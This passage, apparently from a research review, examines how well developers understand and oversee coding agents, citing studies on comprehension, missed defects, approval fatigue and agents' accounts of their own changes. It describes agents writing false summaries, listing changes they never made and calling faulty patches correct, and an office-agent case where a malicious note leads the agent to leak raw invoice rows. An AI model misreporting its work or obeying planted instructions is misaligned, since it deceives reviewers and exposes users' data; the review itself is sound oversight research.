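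Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own code, without being able to open the files. Another model fitted the questions to each student's program. There were three questions of each of these kinds:

- **Names:** which functions, page elements and style rules were in the code.
- **Own code:** which of two snippets that do the same thing was the student's.
- **Purpose:** what a piece of the code was for.
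- **Change:** what would happen if a piece of the code were different. For example, the game finds its status line by the label "status". If the label on the page became "game-status" and nothing else changed, the status line would never update.

Finally, the students had 20 minutes to extend their game. They had to let players win by taking all four corners, colour the symbols and add a reset button. This time everyone could use only the chatbot. Balepur and colleagues hadn't told the students that any of this would follow the first task, and only 16% said they had expected to extend their code.

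### What the students knew about their code

Students with the agent built more accurate games in less time, but their overall comprehension of the code was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. Researchers usually call a gap of that size a large effect. The table shows the average scores and each gap in standard deviations.

| | Agent | Chatbot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
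| Own code | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| Purpose | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| Change | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The widest gap was in recognising their own code, where the agent users did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. This is unsurprising, since someone who has decided how to write a loop is likely to remember the decision. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar result. Immediately after a programming session, 85% of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line they had submitted, compared with 48% of those who had used it. Two days later, 41% of the AI users couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others.

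The gap on the purpose questions matters more because forgetting doesn't explain it. Students saw the relevant snippet with each question and only had to work out what the code did in their game.

On the change questions, the two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding its code. The result is also imprecise. Based on the published standard errors, the true difference could be up to about 17 percentage points in either direction.

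The students who wrote their own games often didn't finish every feature, which might have left them with easier questions. Balepur and colleagues checked and found that the accuracy of a student's game had little bearing on their comprehension score. The effect of code length is harder to rule out. The agent users' main script averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot users, so the agent users had more code to learn in less time.

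A teacher or manager who saw only the finished games also couldn't have told which students knew more. With the agent, students who had done poorly on a background quiz about web programming built games as accurate as those of students who had done well, but they understood their games less.

### Extending the game

The agent users started the second task with better games, yet they did hardly any better at extending them. Balepur and colleagues used a statistical model to separate two opposing effects. In this model, the agent users' more accurate games raised their performance on the extension task by about 18 percentage points, while their weaker comprehension lowered it by about 20. Including a small remaining effect, their overall advantage was 4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

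The researchers assigned the AI tools at random but couldn't randomize how well participants understood the code. Some of the apparent benefit of understanding may therefore come from something else, such as diligence, that helps people both understand a program and extend it. The statistical model adjusted for scores on a 12-question background quiz, which doesn't measure diligence.

### Summaries and diffs were not enough

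The agent users had a diff and a written summary for every run, but still understood their code less well than the students who wrote their own. The diffs and summaries may have helped, but not enough to make up for not writing the code. Every agent user had them, so it's unknown how well the agent users would have done without them.

A different kind of summary might also do better. For these summaries, the model was told to use at most two sentences to name the files it had edited and describe the changes. That left little room to explain the reasons for the changes or how the parts of the game fit together.

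A summary or diff also can't help someone who doesn't read it. Some students felt no need to review the changes because they could see the game working in a preview. One student rarely reviewed them, despite expecting that habit to be "detrimental in the long run".

The students had a fair idea of how well they understood their code. Those who rated their understanding higher tended to score higher on the questions, and the agent users recognised that their understanding was weaker but still preferred the agent to the chatbot. People in other experiments showed less self-knowledge when they were confident about output whose faults they had missed.

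### Which agent users understood more

Balepur and colleagues also looked for habits associated with higher comprehension among the 27 agent users. A student who had several of these habits appears in several rows.

| What the student did | Students | Average comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes file by file | 7 | 77.7% |
| Accepted all changes at once | 20 | 66.4% |
| Rejected changes or edited them by hand | 15 | 66.1% |
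| Sent another request, which accepted the changes automatically | 6 | 61.5% |
| Put requirements into technical terms | 9 | 74.3% |
| Reported problems for the agent to fix | 5 | 69.2% |
| Copied requirements from the task | 25 | 65.4% |
| Asked the agent to explain the code | 6 | 63.5% |

Among students using the agent, the seven who reviewed each file had the highest comprehension, but students chose how to review. These seven also had the highest background scores, 71%, compared with 60% for those who let changes through automatically. The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for background. But a student who is interested in the code may both review each file and remember more of it, so making an uninterested student click "Accept" for each file might not help. The seven students' comprehension was still below the chatbot users' average.

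Students who asked for explanations had a lower average score than students who made any other type of request, though their background scores were slightly higher than those of students who copied requirements. This is very weak evidence against explanations. Only six students asked for them, in about seven requests total. At least four of the six also copied requirements, since 25 of the 27 agent users did. The two groups' averages differ by 1.9 points, which is less than a quarter of one question on a 12-question test. The students may also have asked for explanations because they were already lost.

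Comments, the notes that programmers write inside code, are another form of explanation. Agent users whose scripts had a higher share of comment lines understood their code less well. One student said that comments made it easy to see where to add new features, but that the code was still hard to understand because they hadn't fully reviewed it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that comments may be distracting, but the agent may also have written more of them in programs that were harder to follow, or for students who gave vaguer instructions. Users with longer scripts also understood their code less well, and because the researchers tested each feature of the code separately, they couldn't isolate the effect of comments. Doing so would require giving people the same code with and without comments, as Kaufman and colleagues did with single assertions.

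### Learning a new library with AI help

An earlier experiment seems to give a more favourable picture of explanations. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers as they first used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic, which supported the research, describes the participants as mostly junior, though more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

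They had 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that printed a message every second while other functions ran, and retrieving records and handling the missing ones. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution if asked. Unlike a coding agent, it couldn't edit the files itself. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Its 14 questions covered Trio's concepts, reading code that uses Trio and finding errors in it.

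The programmers with AI scored about 50% and those without it about 65%, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. (The paper and Anthropic's summary both give the gap as 17%, but the published difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15%.) The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical AI user ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think fixing these errors unaided taught people how Trio works. This is plausible because some common errors came from misunderstanding the ideas the quiz covered.

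### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI users' screens and sorted the participants by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
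| Asked only for code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking it to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The seven people who asked only about concepts wrote their own code and fixed their own errors, much like the group without AI, and they got about the same score. Their results therefore don't show that asking for explanations protects understanding. The people in the first two rows are more relevant to coding agents, because they let the AI write code and also asked about it. They averaged about 75%, which is encouraging, but there were only five of them.

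Of the 25 AI users whose recordings the researchers had, 21 asked for at least one explanation, so asking can't have been enough in itself. The other four appear to be the people who asked only for code. If so, all eight people in the bottom two rows asked for an explanation at some point, yet on average they scored lower than the four who never did.

Many of these requests were probably too small to teach anyone much, such as one person's question about whether a pause could last for part of a second. Other participants may not have read the replies closely, since everyone was supposed to work as fast as possible. One said afterwards they wished they had taken the time to understand the assistant's explanations.

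The participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good follow-up questions might have learned more anyway. Anthropic acknowledges that the patterns don't establish a causal link. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the same objection, and describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people in which access to AI raised scores on a later test, taken without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who had used the AI to explain concepts. This result also favours explanations and comes from a larger group, but these people had also chosen how to use the AI.

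### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Participants who asked for explanations had the lowest comprehension in one study and some of the highest scores in the other. This difference could be due to chance, since the comparison is between six students and five programmers, but there are also reasons to expect the two studies to have different results.

The two tests covered different things. Asking how Trio handles errors helps someone answer a quiz about Trio, but asking an agent to explain a whole project produces an overview, which does little to help them remember which of two loops the program contains.

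When and why programmers ask questions may also matter. The two programmers who scored 86% asked about code they already had and were trying to understand. Balepur and colleagues give "First, explain the whole project" as an example of a request for an explanation. An overview like that can prepare someone to read the code or make reading it feel unnecessary.

In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), most participants used AI explanations as a guide while they read the code, but about a quarter let the explanations replace reading it. One of them wrote, "I then almost exclusively read the LLM output instead of the code." Another said that the AI's writing took longer to read and left out vital information that the code would have provided.

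If the same explanation can lead one developer to read the code and another to skip it, the average effect of adding explanations will depend on who gets them and how much time they have. Claude Code's Learning style avoids part of this problem by leaving some lines for the user to write, but neither Shen and Tamkin nor Balepur and colleagues tested it.

### Following an agent through a larger project

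In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) gave people harder tasks than Zic-zac-zoe, which fits in three files. These included fixing bugs in large public projects and writing programs to analyse data from the web. The 20 participants were students, but three-quarters had at least three years of professional programming experience. They all used GitHub Copilot regularly, and none had used a coding agent before. Each spent 40 minutes with Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested code and answered questions, and 40 minutes with an agent called OpenHands.

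Participants completed 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. When they succeeded, they spent 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent, compared with 25.1 minutes with Copilot.

55% of participants said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's. The average answer also favored Copilot, though the result was not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.07$). One participant said that the agent's work "seemed kind of hidden". Another complained that it had created ten files with more than 1,000 lines each. A third participant had to ask whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file and, if so, why. Participants wanted a quick way to see what the agent had done and why the changes were necessary.

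These comments suggest that programming experience doesn't make an agent easy to follow, at least at first. They also show that developers wanted explanations, but not that explanations would have worked. Chen and colleagues didn't test comprehension, and people who use Copilot every week would find it easier to follow than a tool they had just started using. The agent ran on a model from early 2025. A current agent would probably do the tasks better, but it might make larger changes for the developer to understand.

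One participant said they preferred Copilot partly because its bad code and errors helped them understand what had changed. This fits Shen and Tamkin's account of how people learned Trio. An agent that fixes its own errors before anyone sees them saves the developer time, but it also removes some of the developer's chances to learn how the code works.

### Comprehension and oversight

None of these experiments asked people to find a fault that an agent had made. The quiz by Shen and Tamkin came closest because it included questions about finding errors, and AI users fell furthest behind on those questions. But someone answering such a question already knows there is an error to look for.

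Some kinds of comprehension also matter more than others. A developer who forgets a function's name can open the file, but a reviewer who can't tell what the function is for, even with the code on the screen, can't judge whether it does its job. Answering the change questions is probably the closest to finding silent defects, because people have to predict what the program will do under conditions they haven't seen. Balepur and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups on those questions, so it is too early to conclude from agent users' lower overall scores that they would miss more faults.

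There is better evidence that understanding code helps people fix a problem once somebody has noticed it. Students who understood their game better were better at extending it, even after allowing for the game's initial quality. In the billing example, a customer may complain in July that a sale is in the wrong month. A developer who remembers that the code subtracts five hours has a good chance of finding the bug quickly. One who remembers only that the agent "converted the times to New York time" would have to start by reading the code.

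## Missed defects in the laboratory and unread actions at work

*Looks Fine to Me* tested whether people supervising a coding agent found its mistakes. Each of the 36 participants had the agent write six short Python functions. They could read, run and edit the code, or ask the agent about it, before submitting it. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks, had a silent defect in two, and failed the supplied checks in two. The code had to pass the checks before participants could move on, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

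Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 (79%) of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

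People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Fixing a defect and rerunning the checks takes time, so this difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped the people who missed it. The typing records are a little more informative. People went without typing for 62.2% of the time when they fixed the defect and 42.5% when they missed it, which is consistent with stopping to read and think.

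The paper doesn't report how often participants changed code that was already correct. Its figures therefore measure detection but not discrimination.

### A refund that the code ignored

In one task from the experiment, a function had to total each member's charges by adding approved charges, ignoring cancelled ones and subtracting refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds too, so a member who had paid $50 and got it all back would still show a total of $50.

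Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal this defect, because the total should be zero, and so would reading the line that handles refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. Nine of the 12 people who had this defect fixed it, the best result for any task. Only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". Perhaps people know what a refund should do, but few think to test a class that ends at noon with another that starts then. The missing hour in the date example is more like the timetable defect.

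The researchers traced how far each of the 71 attempts got.

| What the participant did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that wasn't the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

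In 29 of the 43 misses, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. An explanation could help in these cases if it included tests to try, such as a charge with an equal refund. It could also help in the five cases where the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't see what it meant. A paragraph on how the function adds up charges probably wouldn't help in either group.

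After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first. About 91% did extra checks in each half, but more of them recognised the defect in the second. Practice may account for part of the improvement, and so may suspicion, since one participant who had failed a task began to think "there might be a trap in the questions". Developers at work rarely find out so quickly what they have missed.

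### Asking the agent to check itself

Some participants handed the checking to the agent as well. They asked it to "check" its solution without saying what to look for, or copied in the instructions and told it to handle edge cases. One had the agent write tests and then ran them. The researchers argue that this works only if the person knows what the tests cover and can interpret the results. An agent that gets the refund rules wrong may well write a test with the same error. By contrast, one participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters and wrote a test that did, and the test failed.

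The study did not vary explanation, since everyone had the same agent and could ask it the same questions. The researchers classed requests for explanation as a separate kind of message but don't report whether the people who sent them fixed more defects. The results show where checking failed, but they can't show whether more text from the agent would have improved or worsened it.

### After a visible failure

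When a silent defect came directly after a task that had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). A failure may make people careful and one success may make them careless again, but these results alone don't establish that.

But the 9% figure comes from only six people, and it is oddly low. When the silent defect came before the visible failure, participants fixed 39%. If the effect of seeing a failure wore off, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. Averaged over both groups, seeing a failure first made almost no difference. (The paper reports an overall rate after a failure of 40%, or 14 of 35, although the two groups add up to 13.) The gap between 50% and 9% remained after adjusting for task difficulty, so it may be partly real, but the evidence is still too weak to base a product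 design on.

### Approving actions without reading them

In the laboratory, people had one function to check and knew that a researcher was watching. At work, a coding agent also asks permission to act, and some of its actions don't appear in the diff. For example, a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how they check generated code and the agents' actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could be due to chance, but the survey is too small to rule out a moderate one. The share who said they often approved actions without close review was lowest for reading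 passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected tools (36%).

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review. Adding a general warning about risk to approval prompts would therefore repeat what many of these developers already know.

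Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve without review four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that careful developers tend both to inspect diffs and to review actions.

The survey relies on people's own accounts of their habits, and it had no question about which actions they had approved in advance through their settings. Approving an action without close review also isn't always a mistake, since a repeated request to list the files in a folder doesn't need studying every time.

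Interviews and observation both suggest that developers often don't read the action log closely. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 mostly skimmed it, if they looked at all, and noticed trouble from indirect signs such as an unusually long run. They tended to give their agents small tasks, which made it easier to wait and look at the result. Some found that correcting an agent halfway through didn't work and that they had to start again, which makes watching less worthwhile. Park and colleagues observed one developer who said of the agent's running output, "Sometimes I read them and sometimes I don't," and another who watched YouTube.

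### Approval fatigue

People who see a lot of approval prompts tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Of 16 AI agent users questioned before an experiment in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

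Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest published figures. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most commands are harmless, so a careful person would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and replaced the command in one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

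The testers were working in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check called auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company didn't publish how many harmless commands the testers or the automated check refused, so we can't calculate how well either distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones. Still, the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and more than six testers in seven approved them.

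Explanations help little on average if few people read them. Suppose that a well-written explanation raises the chance of catching a dangerous command from 20% to 60% among people who read it. If only three people in 16 read it, the average gain is 7.5 percentage points instead of 40. A longer explanation might help those readers more, but fewer people might read it. Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument about the effort of checking also applies here, because after hundreds of harmless prompts, people learn that the next one is probably harmless too.

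Prompts may also take attention away from reviewing the code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half the developers said they sometimes approved generated code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to report doing this. The correlation is weak (0.22) and doesn't show whether either causes the other.

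### What an approval prompt shows

Even a developer who reads every approval prompt may not learn much from them. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Developers get more information, in the form of diffs and plans, when they approve file edits or whole plans, but not when they approve individual commands. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 of the 290 reports involved prompts that gave users too little information. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever is in the file.

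*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when approval prompts contain more information. Its 80 volunteers decided whether to approve actions by an office agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. Because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

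Each person made 12 decisions with one of four prompts. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but stated the action's consequence above the buttons, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. This statement didn't say whether the action broke the user's rule. The last columns of the table show the results of applying the signal detection formulas to the pooled approval rates.

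| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Discrimination, $d'$ | Acceptance bias, $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 1.26 | −0.75 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 1.45 | −0.56 |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 1.60 | −0.35 |
| Same facts with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 1.77 | −0.19 |

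This is one of the few experiments in which more information clearly made people approve fewer bad requests. It did so partly by making them warier, and they also became slightly less willing to approve safe requests. Between the shortest prompt and the one that stated the consequence, acceptance bias changed by about four standard errors and discrimination by only about 1.9, even if one treats every decision as independent.

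The log's benefit is hard to separate from the instruction's. The first two prompts didn't display the user's restriction, and a person can't easily enforce a rule they can't see. Part of the improvement may come from the single line "summary totals only".

Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe. Suppose instead that only 10 in 1,000 were, and that people behaved the same way. With the prompt that states the consequence, they would refuse about three more unsafe requests and about 58 more safe ones than with the short description. The extra refusals would be worthwhile if the unsafe requests would leak customer records, but not if they would overwrite a scratch file. People would probably also be less attentive if nearly every request were safe.

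### Fewer explanations, in better places

A developer who gets 100 prompts a day and spends as long on each as the volunteers did would need about 27 minutes a day for short descriptions and 55 minutes for descriptions that state consequences. Few people will spend that long on prompts that are nearly always harmless. The obvious alternative is to show developers fewer prompts and make each one worth reading.

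Developers seem to want agents to check in as they work. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 engineers, most of them very experienced. Eleven preferred an agent to check in at key milestones, and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The paper also cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 81% of 48 people preferred checkpoints along the way to a single confirmation at the end. These preferences may not show what helps developers, since people in earlier experiments often preferred displays that didn't help them.

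Explaining plans may help more than explaining commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans and 3% of its permission requests. Some of that difference must arise because sending a plan back is a normal way to improve it, and because a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a command. But the rejections show that users don't automatically approve everything.

The reasons developers give for stepping in also favour explaining decisions over explaining commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. In the date example, subtracting five hours is a safe edit, so no filter for dangerous actions would stop it. If the agent ended the planning stage by listing its assumption about the five hours,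 the developer could object.

Hedwig is an experimental coding agent designed to learn when to interrupt the developer. It scores each proposed action on features such as the size of the change, its security risk and the developer's past refusals. If the score is high enough, the agent goes ahead. If the score is in a middle range, the agent goes ahead but leaves a one-line note for later inspection. If the score is lower, the agent stops to ask the developer and briefly explains why. The developer can inspect what the agent has learned and withdraw permission for a particular area.

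Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small tasks with made-up histories of developers' decisions. For an imaginary cautious developer, another AI model judged that four of the 11 edits needed a check-in. Hedwig checked in on all four and two others. Claude Code, with the developer's preferences written into its instructions, checked in on two of the four. For an imaginary relaxed developer, Hedwig interrupted four times when it didn't need to, and Claude Code didn't interrupt at all. Each test ran once, with no real users, so the results show that an agent can adjust its check-ins but not that people then catch more mistakes.

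Approvals are also an unreliable sign of how much oversight a developer wants. In these tests, an approval rate of 90% or more counted as a sign that the developer wanted fewer check-ins. The average Claude Code user approves 97% of prompts and would meet that threshold even without reading any of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns against this inference because repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Hedwig takes some account of how carefully developers review changes, which could help if it can distinguish reading from waiting.

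Tools can also let developers ask for an explanation when they are ready to read one. One person interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues has an agent draw a diagram of how data moves through a large pull request, then checks whether the main parts are present and properly connected. Explanations on request don't distract from other work, but the developer first has to suspect that there is something to look at.

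### Keeping the full record

Any system that shows people less may leave out the one step that mattered. If something goes wrong, a developer with a complete log can compare what the agent wrote with what it did. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom, and 35% of the answers mentioned some way to see what the agent was doing and why. One developer wanted "a persistent, reviewable action log". Yet only 20% of the developers surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

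Some experimental evidence supports giving people the record. The volunteers in the office experiment approved far fewer unsafe requests with the instruction and log than with a short description. In the web-browsing studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants with the list of requirements and assumptions went back to the original full display eight times because they had trouble following the agent's work from the list alone. Those with the flowchart went back four times. On average, participants liked the full display least but ranked it best for checking an answer.

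An agent can keep a full record of every command and its output while showing the developer only a few lines, much as Claude Code does when verbose mode is off. Those lines need to lead people to the right part of the record. The prompt that stated the consequence linked each statement to the logged events behind it. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with this prompt than with the plain log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 with either version.

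Nobody appears to have run the same comparison with a coding agent. Wu and colleagues list it as a hypothesis for future work, and add that a preview of an action's effects should lead to better decisions, "not only to more confidence". The statements in the office experiment were always true, and the design it tested takes them from software that tracks where each file's contents came from, not from the agent's own account. Most products lack this advantage. Hossain and colleagues propose testing next whether people notice deliberately wrong or incomplete statements.

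## Whether agents describe their own work truthfully

When a coding agent writes its own account of a change, the account can be wrong about the code or about the agent's reasons.

In the billing example, the agent wrote in its closing summary that the report now groups sales by New York time. This is false, because the code puts some summer sales in the wrong month. Suppose the agent had instead written, "I subtracted five hours because New York is five hours behind UTC." That would describe the new line correctly but might give the wrong reason, since the agent may have copied the figure from an old comment in the file and added the justification afterwards. The developer can check a description of the code by reading the diff or running the program. A stated reason is much harder to check because the diff doesn't show why the agent chose the figure.

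### Asking questions about an explanation

*ExplainBench* (Pan, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for the easier half of the problem, which is whether agents' explanations describe code correctly. It is based on the idea that someone who has read a good explanation should be able to answer questions about the code. A coding agent first receives a program with a bug, writes a patch (a change meant to fix the bug) and explains it. A second language model then uses the explanation to answer questions about what the buggy code was supposed to do and what happens when the patch is applied. An explanation scores higher when the second model answers more of these questions correctly.

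For example, one could ask a model in which month the patched billing program will count a sale stored as 4:30 a.m. on 1 July. A model that had read only the agent's closing summary would answer July. The program counts the sale in June, so the summary would get no credit. The sentence about subtracting five hours would lead the model to answer June, which is correct even though the patch is faulty, so an agent can explain its code well even when the code is bad.

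ExplainBench ranked agents differently from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that scores agents on fixing real bugs in public projects, so a team that chooses an agent for its success at fixing bugs may not get the one with the most reliable explanations. Pan and colleagues also found that agents often described a patch as correct when it wasn't, which is probably the most harmful mistake for a reviewer deciding whether to merge.

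*RACE-Bench* (2026) tests agents on adding features to existing projects. All three agents it evaluated were good at stating the overall goal of a request but had much more trouble planning the steps to reach it. If the same is true of their closing summaries, a reviewer learns little from a sentence about what a change is for, because the agent will usually get that sentence right even when the patch fails.

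Pan and colleagues then built an auditing agent, which runs extra tests on a patch and corrects the explanation to fit the results. It improved the explanations from every agent they evaluated. For the date fix, the auditor might add that the report miscounts sales just after midnight on 1 July, which would help a reviewer far more than further detail about time zones. But it would have to test a summer date to find this error, and an auditor built on a model similar to the original agent's may overlook the same cases.

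*AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) replaces some of the prose with conditions that a computer can check. These conditions specify which inputs trigger the bug, how the program's internal state goes wrong, and what the wrong output looks like. For the date fix, they might be a sale in the first hour of July, a converted time that is an hour early, and a report that counts the sale in June. Some of the experiments used these conditions to filter out incorrect patches from other agents. A condition can be as wrong as a prose explanation, but it takes only seconds to run.

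A language model also differs from most human readers because it reads every word and may know a famous public project well enough to answer some questions without any explanation. A good score on ExplainBench shows that the explanations contain information a reader could use, but people may not use it. Kaufman and colleagues found that even exact comments did not significantly help programmers judge assertions.

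### Pull requests that describe missing changes

To see how often descriptions go wrong in real projects, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 closed pull requests that five coding agents had written on GitHub. The score was

$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t$$

Here $s_s$ measures whether the length of the description suits the size of the change, $s_f$ measures whether the agent changed the kinds of file it mentioned, such as tests, and $s_t$ measures whether the wording fits the type of task, such as a bug fix. The researchers counted a pull request as mismatched if it scored below 0.61. A description that completely fails the file check can score at most 0.6, so it always counts as mismatched, while one that fails only one of the other checks can still score 0.7.

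This score flagged 406 pull requests (1.7%) as having mismatched descriptions. The researchers also labelled 600 pull requests by hand and found that about a quarter of the flagged ones were false alarms, while the score missed almost half of the real mismatches. If these error rates are accurate, the true figure would be nearer 2.4%.

Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly wrong into eight types. In the most common type (45.4%), the description listed changes that the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or boilerplate.

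Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The breakdown by agent suggests that much of this gap has a more mundane explanation than reviewers noticing the false descriptions and losing trust in the code.

| Agent | Pull requests | Mismatched | Accepted if mismatched | Accepted otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
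| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |

More than half of the mismatches came from GitHub Copilot, and maintainers accepted only eight of those 234. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look out for stock phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". This suggests that many of the mismatched pull requests announced work they didn't contain, which would help explain why so few were accepted. Without Copilot, the counts in the table give an acceptance rate of about 62% for mismatched pull requests and 82% for the rest. A gap also remained when the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, so bad descriptions may well put reviewers off, or the work itself may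 also be worse when the description is bad.

Maintainers took an average of 55.8 hours to merge the mismatched pull requests they accepted, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. A few very slow merges seem to inflate both figures, since the breakdown by agent, which covers 112 of the 115 accepted mismatches, implies averages of about 34 and 13 hours. Most of the extra time may have been waiting rather than wasted effort, as Gong and colleagues describe it, because mismatched pull requests received slightly fewer reviews and comments than the others.

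Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, reached a more favorable conclusion from the same collection of pull requests. They compared 24,014 pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people, and measured how similar each description was to its diff. Some measures counted shared words, and others used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text's meaning. Agents' descriptions were slightly more similar to their diffs than people's on every measure. On one of the embedding measures, where 1 is the maximum, agents averaged 0.94 and people 0.93.

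The two studies are compatible. Ogenrwot and Businge included only merged pull requests, and maintainers had rejected most of the mismatched ones. Ogenrwot and Businge also removed agents' pull requests that lacked patch text, which would exclude empty ones. And if one description in fifty is badly wrong, the average over thousands of descriptions hardly changes.

Similarity is also a weak test of truth. "Subtracts five hours" and "subtracts four hours" would get very similar scores because they are about the same thing. When Gong and colleagues tried an embedding model as a detector, it flagged 60% of all pull requests as mismatched, but only 8% of those it flagged in the hand-labelled sample were actually mismatched.

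The checks in both studies would miss the summary of the date fix, because its length is reasonable, it mentions tests and the agent did add one, and its wording fits the diff. The two studies do show that agents' descriptions are nearly always on topic, and that a small minority are so far off that crude checks can find them. Detecting descriptions that are on topic but wrong about what the code does requires something more like ExplainBench.

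### Reports of success

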